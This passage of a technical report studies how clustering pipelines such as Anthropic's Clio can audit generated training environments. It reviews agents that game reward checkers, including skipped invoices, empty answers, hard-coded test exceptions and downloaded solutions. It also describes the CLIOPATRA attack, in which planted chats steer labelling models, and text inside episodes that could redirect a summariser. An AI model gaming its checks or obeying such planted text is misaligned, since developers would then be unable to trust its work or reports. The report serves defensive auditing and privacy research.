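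Many of these differences would be harmless in an audit. If one run puts the skipped invoices in a cluster with skipped calendar checks and another run separates them, the auditor will notice the shortcut either way. It would be more worrying if the shortcut had its own cluster in three runs out of ten and was mixed into clusters about office work in the other seven. An auditor should therefore repeat the clustering and count how often each suspicious group reappears.

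### Records that aren't conversations

Anthropic tested Clio only on chat. The closest evidence for agents comes from *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), which clustered several kinds of records by the user's goal, including records from agents that shopped online or worked with databases and operating systems. The clusters were highly stable on all but two datasets, one about insurance and one about code. Records in those two could be grouped in more than one sensible way, such as by programming language or by type of question.

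The researchers also tried having GPT-4.1 label the records one at a time, either reusing an earlier label or creating a new one. The results changed with the order of the data. For the shopping agents, the model put every record under "Online Shopping and Purchase", which is correct, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about how the agents behaved. Stable clusters can be just as uninformative about behavior if they reflect only the subject of the task.

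### Evaluations by other groups

Other developers, including the makers of Kura, have rebuilt Clio's design. Phylliida (2025), in *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, published the output of a version run on about 400,000 conversations using Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Readers can browse the clusters and open individual conversations, which helps them spot mistakes but doesn't give an error rate.

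In *Urania*, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version of Clio to compare with a system that has stronger privacy guarantees. A language model rated how well the cluster descriptions from each system summarised the original conversations, and both systems averaged below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. These scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's 99 per cent for cluster titles, because the two tests measured different things. "Help debug Python code" can be an accurate title for a cluster but a poor summary of any one conversation in it. The low scores are a reason not to use a cluster's label as a description of each record in it.

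Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Calliope*, ran their own version of Clio on labelled datasets, including 13,000 banking queries with 77 known intents. They ran each setting ten times and measured agreement with the known labels. They also gave a language model five summaries from one cluster and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. In a separate test, the model had to match a group of summaries to the right cluster description. In their written conclusions, they compare two privacy-preserving systems and don't give a verdict on Clio. An auditor could easily reuse these tests, since they don't require access to the pipeline's inner workings.

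Cohen and colleagues warn that known labels are useful only if they match the purpose of the clustering. If the labels on film reviews record whether the reviewer liked the film, a system that correctly groups the reviews by genre will score badly. Likewise, a system that correctly groups environments by subject will score badly if the labels record known shortcuts.

### Planting records of known type

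The reconstruction test should work well on generated worlds. Claude wrote Anthropic's test conversations by imitating human users, who may write quite differently. An auditor can make test worlds with the same generator that made the training set, so they should resemble the training worlds more closely than Anthropic's test conversations resembled real ones. The auditor can also choose exactly how many worlds of each type to make.

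The auditor can plant these worlds, whose types are known, in the real collection instead of putting them in a separate dataset, and then check whether the pipeline finds them. For example, the auditor could add five kinds of shortcut to 100,000 office episodes, in groups of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 episodes, and count how many of each kind land in a cluster whose label describes the shortcut. If the pipeline found only the two largest groups, the lack of a cluster for some other fault wouldn't show that the fault was rare or absent. The auditor should also rotate the shortcuts between group sizes, because one kind may be easier to find than another.

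Some of the planted records should be harmless episodes that resemble faulty ones. For example, an agent might open no invoices because the folder is empty. If the pipeline groups that episode with ones in which agents skipped the work, the auditor has found a false alarm.

Each label has to describe the record itself, whether that record is a world or an episode. A generator can reliably make a faulty world whose scoring rule checks only that a report exists, but an agent in that world may still sort every invoice, and that episode would show no shortcut. If the records are episodes, the auditor should check the training log and count only those in which the agent took the shortcut.

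The main weakness of planted records is that they are often cleaner than real ones. When asked for a world with a broken scoring rule, a generator may produce an obvious example with a single fault. A world that wasn't planted might have a partly broken rule, a missing file and an agent that does half the work. The pipeline could therefore find nearly all the planted episodes but miss most of the real ones.

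Anthropic's own test may have had this problem. Each artificial conversation started from one message on one narrow topic, so the test probably included few of the long, multi-topic conversations on which the summaries failed most often. Claude also wrote the conversations it summarised, and its own phrasing may have been easier for it to classify than text written by others.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could find one intruder among five sentences. The model succeeded about 94 per cent of the time when the other four came from near the centre of a cluster, but only 72 to 77 per cent of the time when they were random members of the cluster. The study didn't use planted records, but the drop suggests that a test made of examples near a cluster's centre can considerably overstate performance on randomly chosen ones.

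An auditor can make planted records harder to detect by starting from real episodes and changing as little as possible. For example, they can take an ordinary invoice task, weaken one line of its scoring rule and run the agent again. They can also combine several faults, or keep episodes in which the agent skipped only some of the invoices. Training a simple classifier to tell planted records from the rest helps too. If it can also pick out harmless planted records, the planted records have some giveaway, such as a repeated phrase, that the clustering may be picking up as well.

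The auditor should also test the pipeline on faulty episodes that people found by reading the real collection, and report those results separately. If the pipeline finds 90 per cent of the planted faults but only 60 per cent of the natural ones, 60 per cent is the better estimate of what it will find in practice. Even that may be too high, because the faults people notice while reading are probably easier to detect.

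## Clio's privacy protections, the attacks on them, and which are needed for generated data

People tell Claude about their illnesses, debts and employers, so Anthropic designed Clio to let analysts study these conversations without learning who had them. Anthropic treats information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Formal privacy guarantees put a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal, but Anthropic found them difficult to apply to a system that writes free text. Clio instead uses four layers of protection, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss.

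### The four layers

Clio protects privacy in four layers. Suppose the owner of a bakery in a small town asks Claude how to deal with the bakery's debts. First, the summary prompt bans names and personal details, so the summary might mention only a small business in debt. Second, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both minimums because one person could ask about the same debts 200 times. Third, the model that writes the cluster labels is also told to leave out private information. Finally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates each label for privacy, and Clio removes the clusters whose labels reveal too much.

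| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or very small group | A request about a CV, with the person's details |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A group of several thousand people | An invitation to visit family in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
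| 5 | Nobody | An analogy for two data types in Python |

Anthropic treats a score of 3 or more as acceptable. The scale measures how easily a reader could identify someone, not how sensitive the subject is. In the prompt's examples, a discussion of severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because nothing in it points to a particular person.

Anthropic also used this auditing model to measure how well the layers worked on 5,000 conversations. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries. Almost all the cluster labels scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

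These figures depend on the auditing model's judgement, so Anthropic tested it on 1,237 labels, 630 of which contained private information. The model classified 98 per cent correctly, making about 25 mistakes. If every mistake was a private label passed as safe, it missed about 4 per cent of the private labels. Anthropic made the private examples by inserting invented names, addresses and financial details into harmless labels. Such details are probably easier to spot than a set of ordinary facts that together fit only one person.

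### An attack with planted chats

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They wrote 100 realistic medical chats to serve as targets and mixed them with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knows the targeted person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which of 47 diseases that person has.

The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that k-means is likely to put them all in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain text that steers the models towards including the disease in the label. The attacker plants one chat fewer than the minimum cluster size, so the cluster normally appears in the results only if the target's chat has joined it. The attacker can therefore use the threshold, which is meant to hide the target, to detect the target's chat.

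Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right disease for 22 per cent of the targets. A cautious version of the attack answered only when a label revealed a disease. When Qwen models ran the pipeline, the attack answered for 65 per cent of the targets, and 98.4 per cent of its answers were correct. When Claude models ran it, the attack answered for only 17 per cent, but all its answers were correct. The widely quoted figure of 65 per cent comes from the Qwen models, and Anthropic hadn't written Clio's prompts for them.

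Larger datasets made the attack harder. In a test with Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack gave an answer for 26 per cent of targets in a dataset of 1,000 chats, 8 per cent in one of 10,000 and 2 per cent in one of 100,000. All its answers were still correct at the largest size, so a few people would remain exposed even when the average risk was low.

The first layer had let much of this information through before the attack began. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries included the disease for 49 of the 100 targets and the gender for 53. The attacker already knows whom the planted chats describe and needs only the disease, which arguably falls outside the prompt's ban on identifying details because a disease alone identifies nobody.

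The auditing model failed for the same reason. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 labels from which the attack had extracted the correct disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half got a score of 5, with explanations that the labels contained no names and that the medical conditions were common. Switching to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't help. The model is given only the label, so it can't account for what the attacker already knows.

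### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publication. They say the company questioned whether the attack was feasible in practice, acknowledged the general risk, and described possible defences, including better filtering and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had let three outside groups use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to run their own studies. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May but saw only cluster labels and totals. Anthropic staff read every label before release, and the company published the results.

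Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit, described in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the released clusters. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the label repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation but plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

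The appendix calls an attack with planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker wouldn't know when Anthropic was collecting the sample or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a tight cluster and pass both automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues answer that the pilot makes the attack more plausible, because outside researchers, or people they know, may learn the details of a study in advance. They add that malicious groups already send AI services large numbers of automated conversations. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems most likely today.

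The Imperial audit can't settle this disagreement, because the team received finished clusters, when it was too late to plant anything. But random sampling does seem a strong defence. If the sample contains one conversation in every hundred, the target's conversation has a 99 per cent chance of being left out, and then the attack fails however well it is designed. The attacker would also have to send 5,000 planted chats to get about 50 into the sample. The number selected would typically vary by about seven either way, so stopping just below the threshold would be largely a matter of luck.

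The minimum number of accounts should also help, because an attacker would need many of them. The algorithm published for the local copy checks only the number of chats in a cluster, but the real Clio also checks the number of accounts. The risk to any one user of the live system is therefore probably small, mainly because of sampling, secrecy about timing and the need for many accounts. The experiments show that a determined attacker can get past the layers that depend on a model's judgement.

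### Planting secrets to measure leaks

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested for accidental leaks instead of deliberate attacks. The benchmark consists of 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. A program inserted traceable strings called canaries, such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers, into about 60 per cent of them. Mehta then clustered the conversations and searched the published descriptions for exact copies of the canaries.

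When the descriptions quoted example conversations, canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then hid every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching software to remove contact details and canary-like strings. No canaries leaked after that, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Neither result is surprising, because descriptions that quote conversations will repeat some of their contents, and the software searched for the same kinds of string that Mehta had planted. The test didn't use a language model to write the descriptions, so it doesn't measure Clio's leak rate. It also applied the two defences only together, so the zero could be due mostly to the software.

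The 22 clusters that the threshold hid made up 41 per cent of the total but contained only about 7 per cent of the canaries, which suggests that they held a similarly small share of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore remove much of the variety in a collection but few of its conversations, and someone auditing generated worlds would lose the unusual ones first.

### A formal guarantee and its cost

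Urania, the Google system that the previous section compared with a simplified Clio, provides a formal guarantee called differential privacy. This limits how much one record can affect the output. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For any set E of possible outputs, the system M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, including one conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who sees the output therefore learns little about whether that conversation was in the data.

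Liu and colleagues get this guarantee by adding random noise wherever the system takes information from the conversations. A private version of k-means chooses approximate cluster centres. The system then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A language model writes each cluster's final description from these keywords, without access to the conversations or their summaries.

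Urania's privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to remove names. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of AI image generation, gives this as an advantage of using Urania on people's prompts.

Each noisy step adds to the total ε. The table includes one unit for the cluster sizes and one for choosing the keyword list. Topic coverage is the share of the topics in the simplified Clio's output that Urania also found.

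| Total ε | Maximum factor, e^ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 0.907 |
| 17 | 24 million | 0.723 |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 0.461 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.078 |

Urania kept most topics only when its formal privacy guarantee was too weak to mean much. At the strictest setting, it lost more than 90% of topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private k-means, which found fewer usable centres and put some far from any conversation. Noise can also make an empty cluster look large enough to publish, and Urania then describes it with random keywords.

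A weak guarantee can still help against a particular attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tried theirs on Urania with ε = 25, only 15 to 51 per cent of its confident answers were correct, depending on the models. With ε = 50 and Qwen models, all of them were. (Peter Kairouz, of Google, co-wrote both papers, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful.)

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system designed to recover some of the lost detail. The system starts from a list of questions analysts want to answer, sorts the records into categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. Because noisy counts can miss rare categories, a language model suggests others that probably belong. On WildChat, SHIP's accuracy on questions with definite answers was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier private method. But the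 model can suggest only predictable categories, so its suggestions wouldn't help an auditor find unexpected faults.

### Worlds with no real people in them

If a generator invents its worlds from general themes, an internal audit puts nobody's privacy at risk, and Clio's privacy layers mostly hinder the auditor. The ban on proper nouns is the clearest example. Suppose an invented company called Harlow & Finch appears in 30,000 of the 100,000 office worlds, always with its invoices in the same folder. The agent may learn to go straight to that folder instead of looking for the invoices. A summary that mentions only "a company" would hide the repetition. File names, software packages and error messages are just as useful as company names, and the auditor should explicitly ask for summaries to include them.

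Clio's auditing model could reject a large share of harmless labels, because its prompt gives a score of 1 to text that contains names and the model can't tell whether an accountant in a generated world is a real person. An auditor should switch this model off, or keep it only for worlds that the developer plans to publish, since a generator may reproduce facts about real people from its training data.

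The auditor can also read the episodes, whereas Anthropic's outside partners couldn't read the conversations. Anthropic found that conversations could end up in misleading categories because of how a question was worded, and that these errors were hard to catch when nobody could read the originals. It withheld all results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected such an error. Anthropic also warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. An auditor who asks what went wrong in each episode should allow the answer "nothing notable" and read a sample to check.

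### Worlds made from private data

Privacy does matter when the seeds come from customers' logs or private code. The unit to protect is then the person or organisation behind the seed. One log can seed thousands of episodes, all with the same customer's folder structure and unusual way of working. A cluster of 2,000 of these episodes would pass a 50-episode threshold, although it describes only one customer. Mehta similarly notes that a minimum of 25 conversations doesn't guarantee 25 different people.

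Differential privacy has the same weakness. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting users with many conversations as an open problem. When k records come from one source, the effective ε for that source can be k times as large. If the system treats each episode as a separate record with ε = 1, and one log seeded 1,000 episodes, the effective ε for that log could be 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection. The developer would have to treat all the episodes from a source as one record, or limit how many each source contributes to the clustering.

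Setting the privacy threshold on distinct sources avoids counting the same source more than once. A customer who supplied 300 logs, for example, should count once. The generator needs to label each world with the identity of every source, including the sources of both logs when a world combines two, and the pipeline has to carry those labels through to the clusters.

Counting distinct seeds also reveals repetition, even when the seeds contain nothing private. These three made-up clusters are all the same size.

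| Cluster | Episodes | Distinct seeds | Share from the largest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices and write a report | 10,000 | 3 | 40% |
| Move a clashing meeting | 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Repair failing software tests | 10,000 | 800 | 1% |

The invoice cluster's 10,000 episodes may contain only three underlying tasks with different names and numbers, so the agent could do well on all of them by memorising three procedures. The meeting cluster has 50 seeds, but one supplied 9,951 episodes and the other 49 supplied one each, so the auditor needs the largest seed's share as well as the number of seeds. The software cluster draws on many seeds but could still be repetitive if they are near-copies of one another, so the developer should remove duplicate seeds before counting.

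A low seed count isn't always a fault, because a developer may want a lot of practice on one difficult task. But it is a reason for the auditor to read a few episodes from each seed and see how much they differ.

The pipeline should hide clusters with too few sources from readers who aren't allowed to see the private seeds. Auditors who are allowed to see the seeds should get those clusters too, since they may contain the worst repetition. Anthropic drops the thresholds in its own safety investigations. For outside readers, hiding a small cluster is safer for the audit than merging it with others. Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to show, and says that some released clusters combine distinct activities as a result. In an audit, merging could hide a fault under an unrelated label.

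Thresholds don't remove secrets from the text. Annamalai and colleagues also tested 100 artificial requests for programming help, each containing a secret key for an online service and instructions for the model to reproduce it exactly. With Claude models running the pipeline, the attack recovered 56 of the keys. Private code used as seeds often contains such keys.

Secrets are easiest to remove from the seeds, before the generator copies them into many environments. Software can search each seed once for keys and contact details, and replace each real name with one invented name used throughout. This keeps the detail the auditor needs, such as whether the same company recurs. Pattern-matching will miss indirect descriptions, such as the only hospital in a named valley, so someone should also read the most sensitive seeds.

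The developer can then test the whole process with canaries. For example, they could add a unique, meaningless phrase to each of 100 private seeds, generate the worlds, run the agent and search the cluster labels for the phrases. This would show whether text from a customer's log can reach a label, though it wouldn't detect a secret that a model had paraphrased.

### Text that steers the summariser

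The attack on Clio worked partly because language models don't reliably separate the text they are describing from the instructions they should follow. A summariser that reads generated episodes has the same weakness, even if nobody is trying to attack it.

Generated worlds contain many instructions, and the summariser might follow them or report a claim in them as something that happened. An office world may include an email telling an assistant to treat a task as complete, and a text simulator's set-up includes instructions for a model on how to behave as a computer. Some developers also put misleading instructions into web pages to teach agents to ignore them.

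Seeds can make the effect much stronger. In the attack, the planted chats made up nearly the whole cluster, so the labelling model read the same steering text many times. If a seed contains a similar passage, the generator may copy it into 5,000 worlds. The shared passage makes their summaries more alike, so k-means groups them, and the labelling model again reads many summaries influenced by the same text.

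A summariser may also repeat an agent's claims, such as "all invoices sorted", without checking whether the agent opened any files. If the developer uses the summaries to decide which episodes to train on, training could favour agents that describe their work convincingly. This is a prediction from how reinforcement learning works, and the experiments on Clio don't test it.

Several changes should reduce the problem. The prompt can clearly mark the episode as material to describe, and the pipeline can take rewards and file counts directly from the training log. For important questions, the summariser can choose from a fixed list of answers, so text from the episode is less likely to end up in a label. Annamalai and colleagues expect fixed categories to make open-ended extraction unlikely in OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use, but think other attacks would remain possible. Fixed answers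 can still be wrong and can't describe a fault that isn't on the list, so the auditor also needs some open-ended questions.

An auditor can plant a harmless instruction in episodes to measure how often it affects the summariser's output. They could take 200 ordinary episodes and add a note to a file in each one, asking any reader to mention the colour turquoise. If "turquoise" appears in 30 of the new summaries and in none of the originals, the note has influenced at least 15 per cent of the new summaries. The auditor should also try the note in emails, web pages and error messages, because the summariser may follow it in one place and not in another.

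## How Clio is run for safety investigations, and what happens to rare records

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse of its models, and for this it switches off two of the four privacy layers. It keeps clusters of any size, even if all the conversations come from one account, and skips the check that removes revealing labels. Staff can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. To compensate, Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results. The paper mentions no change to the other two layers, so the summaries presumably still leave out names.

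### Why this version suits an audit better

Auditing generated worlds is more like these investigations than like Anthropic's published studies of how people use Claude. A study of common uses loses little if a cluster of 15 conversations drops out, but that cluster may be the one an auditor is looking for. The auditor also needs to find the source of a fault. Just as Anthropic's investigators trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it, which they can close, an auditor would trace a cluster to its seeds, or to the version of the generator that made the worlds, and repair those.

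In both cases, someone eventually has to read the records. Clio's traces feature makes this easy for synthetic data, but the representative examples it shows mostly confirm the cluster's label. An auditor should also read some episodes chosen at random and some that fit the cluster badly.

The auditor should then check any suspicion against the full log. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report doing this in *Avalon-M1*, while training groups of agents in 147 environments. Every one to three days, they extracted a short record from each of 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions and searched the records for signs of cheating. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. For the three best-scoring sessions in each environment, they also rebuilt what the agents had submitted and checked what it did. Over the whole run, they made 305 fixes to the environment code.

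Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone. Its staff review the conversations in a suspicious cluster before acting against any account.

### Abuse that no single conversation shows

The search-engine spam network appeared in Clio as a large cluster of harmless-looking requests for search keywords, all on one topic but from many accounts. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. Clio found a second network through a long, complex prompt that many accounts had used to start sexual role-play. Anthropic says that a search for matching text would have missed several of these attempts, and that Clio caught them because it compares meaning.

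The invented company whose invoices are always in the same folder is a similar problem in generated data. Each episode is fine on its own, so an auditor would notice the fault only by seeing thousands of them together.

Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer's desktop. It had tested the feature for harms it could think of, but expected to have missed some. Claude first picked out the conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio then clustered them. Anthropic says the results helped it refine its safety measures and act against some accounts, but doesn't describe the clusters. It also doesn't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless in any of these cases. The cases therefore show that Clio can find coordinated abuse, but not how reliably.

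Anthropic's safety researchers built another system for the same launch, and *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes it. A model summarises each interaction. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. A single request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the report can show which because it covers many requests. It also cites particular interactions, which a reviewer reads along with a random sample.

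This work gives some evidence that agents' episodes can be summarised accurately. The interactions ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots, and the summaries to a few hundred. Reviewers judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. An audit needs a stricter standard because it has to catch skipped work, which doesn't look harmful.

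An auditor could use the same method with seeds in place of users. A model would read the summaries of several hundred episodes from one seed and report what they had in common, with citations. This would be a good way to notice when the agent follows the same path through every world made from that seed.

### Comparing two scores in each cluster

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers, the automated systems that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated each of 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Anthropic then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

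Across clusters, the concern scores and the share of conversations the classifiers flagged had a correlation of r = 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The clusters where they disagreed were useful because they pointed to classifier errors. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for advice on CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. These were false positives. In a cluster titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", the concern scores were high but the classifiers had flagged only 31 per cent of conversations, which pointed to false negatives.

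Anthropic treated the concern score as correct in this comparison. It had some reason to, since Claude's scores and human scores ranked a set of 200 conversations similarly (a rank correlation of 0.84). But when two scores disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and someone has to read the conversations to find out which.

### Finding a faulty reward checker

The same comparison could expose faults in the reward checker, the program or model that decides how much reward an episode gets. The auditor would need a second judgement of whether the agent did the work, and would compare that judgement with the reward in each cluster.

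| Cluster | Episodes | Got full reward | Did the work, by the second score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices and write a report | 1,000 | 94% | 21% | +73 |
| Move a clashing meeting | 1,000 | 71% | 69% | +2 |
| Repair failing software tests | 1,000 | 38% | 61% | −23 |
| All clusters | 100,000 | 62% | 61% | +1 |

The checker for the invoice tasks seems to reward unfinished work, and the one for the software tasks seems to reject good work. Neither fault is visible in the bottom row, where the one-point difference is too small to cause concern.

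Checkers' mistakes tend to concentrate in particular kinds of episode. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes a training experiment in which an agent learned to fool the checker in search tasks, which required only one action that changed anything. The agent filled that action with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model doing the checking. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports that realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and software commands also produced structured regions of wrongly accepted answers. It recommends running a looser and a stricter checker on the same answers and inspecting any disagreements.

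The pattern of a checker's mistakes can matter more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with deliberate faults. When the checker made a moderate number of random mistakes, training was slower but ended at about the same level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models' true performance stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write something that looked like code and follow it with an arbitrary number. The checker's overall error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

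A gap between the two scores doesn't always mean that training will suffer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such experiments, describes one where leaky software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs after the model discovered answers, most of them empty, that the checker wrongly accepted. When the gap is large, an auditor should therefore read the episodes to see whether the agent could easily repeat whatever fooled the checker.

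### Where the second score comes from

The second score has to use information that the reward checker didn't. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues this formally. Suppose the checker accepts answers A and B, and either both are correct or only A is. The model receives the same rewards in both cases, so training goes exactly the same way, and we can't tell from the training record alone which case is true. This assumes that the record contains no other evidence of correctness, such as a count of the invoices the agent opened.

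A language model can provide the second score, but if it accepts the agent's claims as readily as the first checker did, the two scores will be nearly the same and the cluster will look fine.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows the advantage of running code where possible. Rajan examined 873 code changes from a coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests but whose text differed from the known correct fix. When he ran both versions on the same inputs, 19.4 per cent of the changes behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the task description mentioned. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A language model judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded, and further reviews by models put the figure between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent. One wrong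 fix just made an exception for the exact input that the test checked.

Rajan also had a model judge whether newly written tests would block known wrong fixes. He could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. Judging tests this way is harder than judging whether an agent opened a file, but the error rate is still a good reason to use a program for the second score when a program can answer the question.

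Even without a second score, the rewards can contain clues. Zarov and colleagues looked for many sessions with exactly the same score. In one environment, agents had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with a score of 28.74. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input got this score, which was 75 per cent of the best honest result.

### Rare records

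All of these methods work best on faults that recur. The Clio paper says that the system is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't conclusively prove that something is absent. A rare record can go unnoticed because it wasn't sampled or because it is hidden inside a cluster.

The first problem is easy to calculate. If a type of record makes up a share p of everything a generator produces, the chance that a random sample of n records contains at least one is

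1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a type of record makes up 1 in 100,000 records, a sample of 100,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of including one. A 95 per cent chance requires about 300,000 records, or roughly 3/p, where p is the type's share of all records. So an auditor who finds none of a certain type in 100,000 records can say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it makes up less than about 3 in 100,000.

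This assumes that the auditor recognises every such record in the sample. If the pipeline finds only 60 per cent of them, the limit rises to 5 in 100,000. Planted records can help to estimate the percentage found.

Sampling matters less if the 100,000 episodes are the entire training set and the pipeline reads them all, because the data it reads will then include even a single faulty episode. The calculation still applies to what the generator might produce in the next batch.

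The second problem remains even when the pipeline reads everything. Suppose 5 of the 500 records in a cluster are faulty. The chance that at least one of them is among the 50 summaries Claude reads for the label is

1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × 447/497 × 446/496) ≈ 41%.

In most of these cases, Claude would see only one faulty record among the 50 and would leave the fault out of the name, because it is prompted to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries. Giving it more summaries would be of limited help. It would have to read about 225 of the 500 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a faulty record, and faulty records would still be only about 1 per cent of what it read.

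Rare faults may be a bigger concern in training than in a study of conversations, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. After about 50 training steps, the models had adapted to the checker, and it accepted nearly every wrong answer they gave. A shortcut that appears in five episodes this week could appear in thousands next week, so repeating the audit during training, as Zarov and colleagues did, gives the auditor more chances to find it. Repeating the audit doesn't help with a rare event that matters on its own, such as a single episode containing a customer's password.

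### Ways to find them

If the auditor knows what to look for, a screener can concentrate the rare records before clustering. Suppose 50 of 100,000 episodes contain a certain shortcut, and the screener selects 90 per cent of them along with 1 per cent of the ordinary episodes. It would miss five faulty episodes and pass on the other 45 with about 1,000 ordinary ones. The faulty share would rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 23, and if clusters held around 50 episodes each, the faulty ones could nearly fill a cluster.

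If a fault leaves an exact trace, a plain text search can find it even in a single record, and takes less compute than Clio. Zarov and colleagues searched for commands that downloaded code from outside the environment. In one set of software tasks, they found that the model had fetched the project or the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

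An auditor with only a general suspicion can have a model score every episode, much as Claude scored conversations for concern. The model might rate, from 1 to 5, how far the agent's route to the reward departed from what the task required. The auditor should then sort clusters by their number of top scores rather than their average, because an average can hide rare episodes. If 495 episodes in a cluster score 1 and five score 5, the average is 1.04. Anthropic's chart of the safety classifiers omitted clusters averaging below 1.75 for readability, and a cluster of 500 would need 94 top scores to reach that cutoff if the rest scored 1. If the model also mistakenly gave the top score to 1 in 1,000 ordinary episodes, there would be about 100 false alarms in the whole set, few enough for a person to read.

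Smaller clusters also help, but only up to a point. With 50 episodes per cluster, Claude could read every summary before writing the label. But the five faulty episodes would still make up at most a tenth of their cluster, and they might be split across several. They could form a majority only in a cluster of nine or fewer, and dividing 100,000 episodes that finely would produce over 11,000 labels. It makes more sense to divide only the clusters that already look suspicious. Anthropic did something like this before the 2024 elections, when it reran Clio to follow up on clusters its staff had flagged.

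To look for faults that nobody has thought of, the auditor can also list outliers, which are the episodes whose embeddings are farthest from the centre of their cluster. Reading the 200 farthest episodes would take a day or two at most if the auditor started with the summaries. Many will be harmless oddities, such as a task in an unusual language. The list will also miss any shortcut that the summary doesn't mention, because such an episode will probably be near the centre of an ordinary cluster.

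## Hodoscope and Taxi: clustering what agents do, step by step

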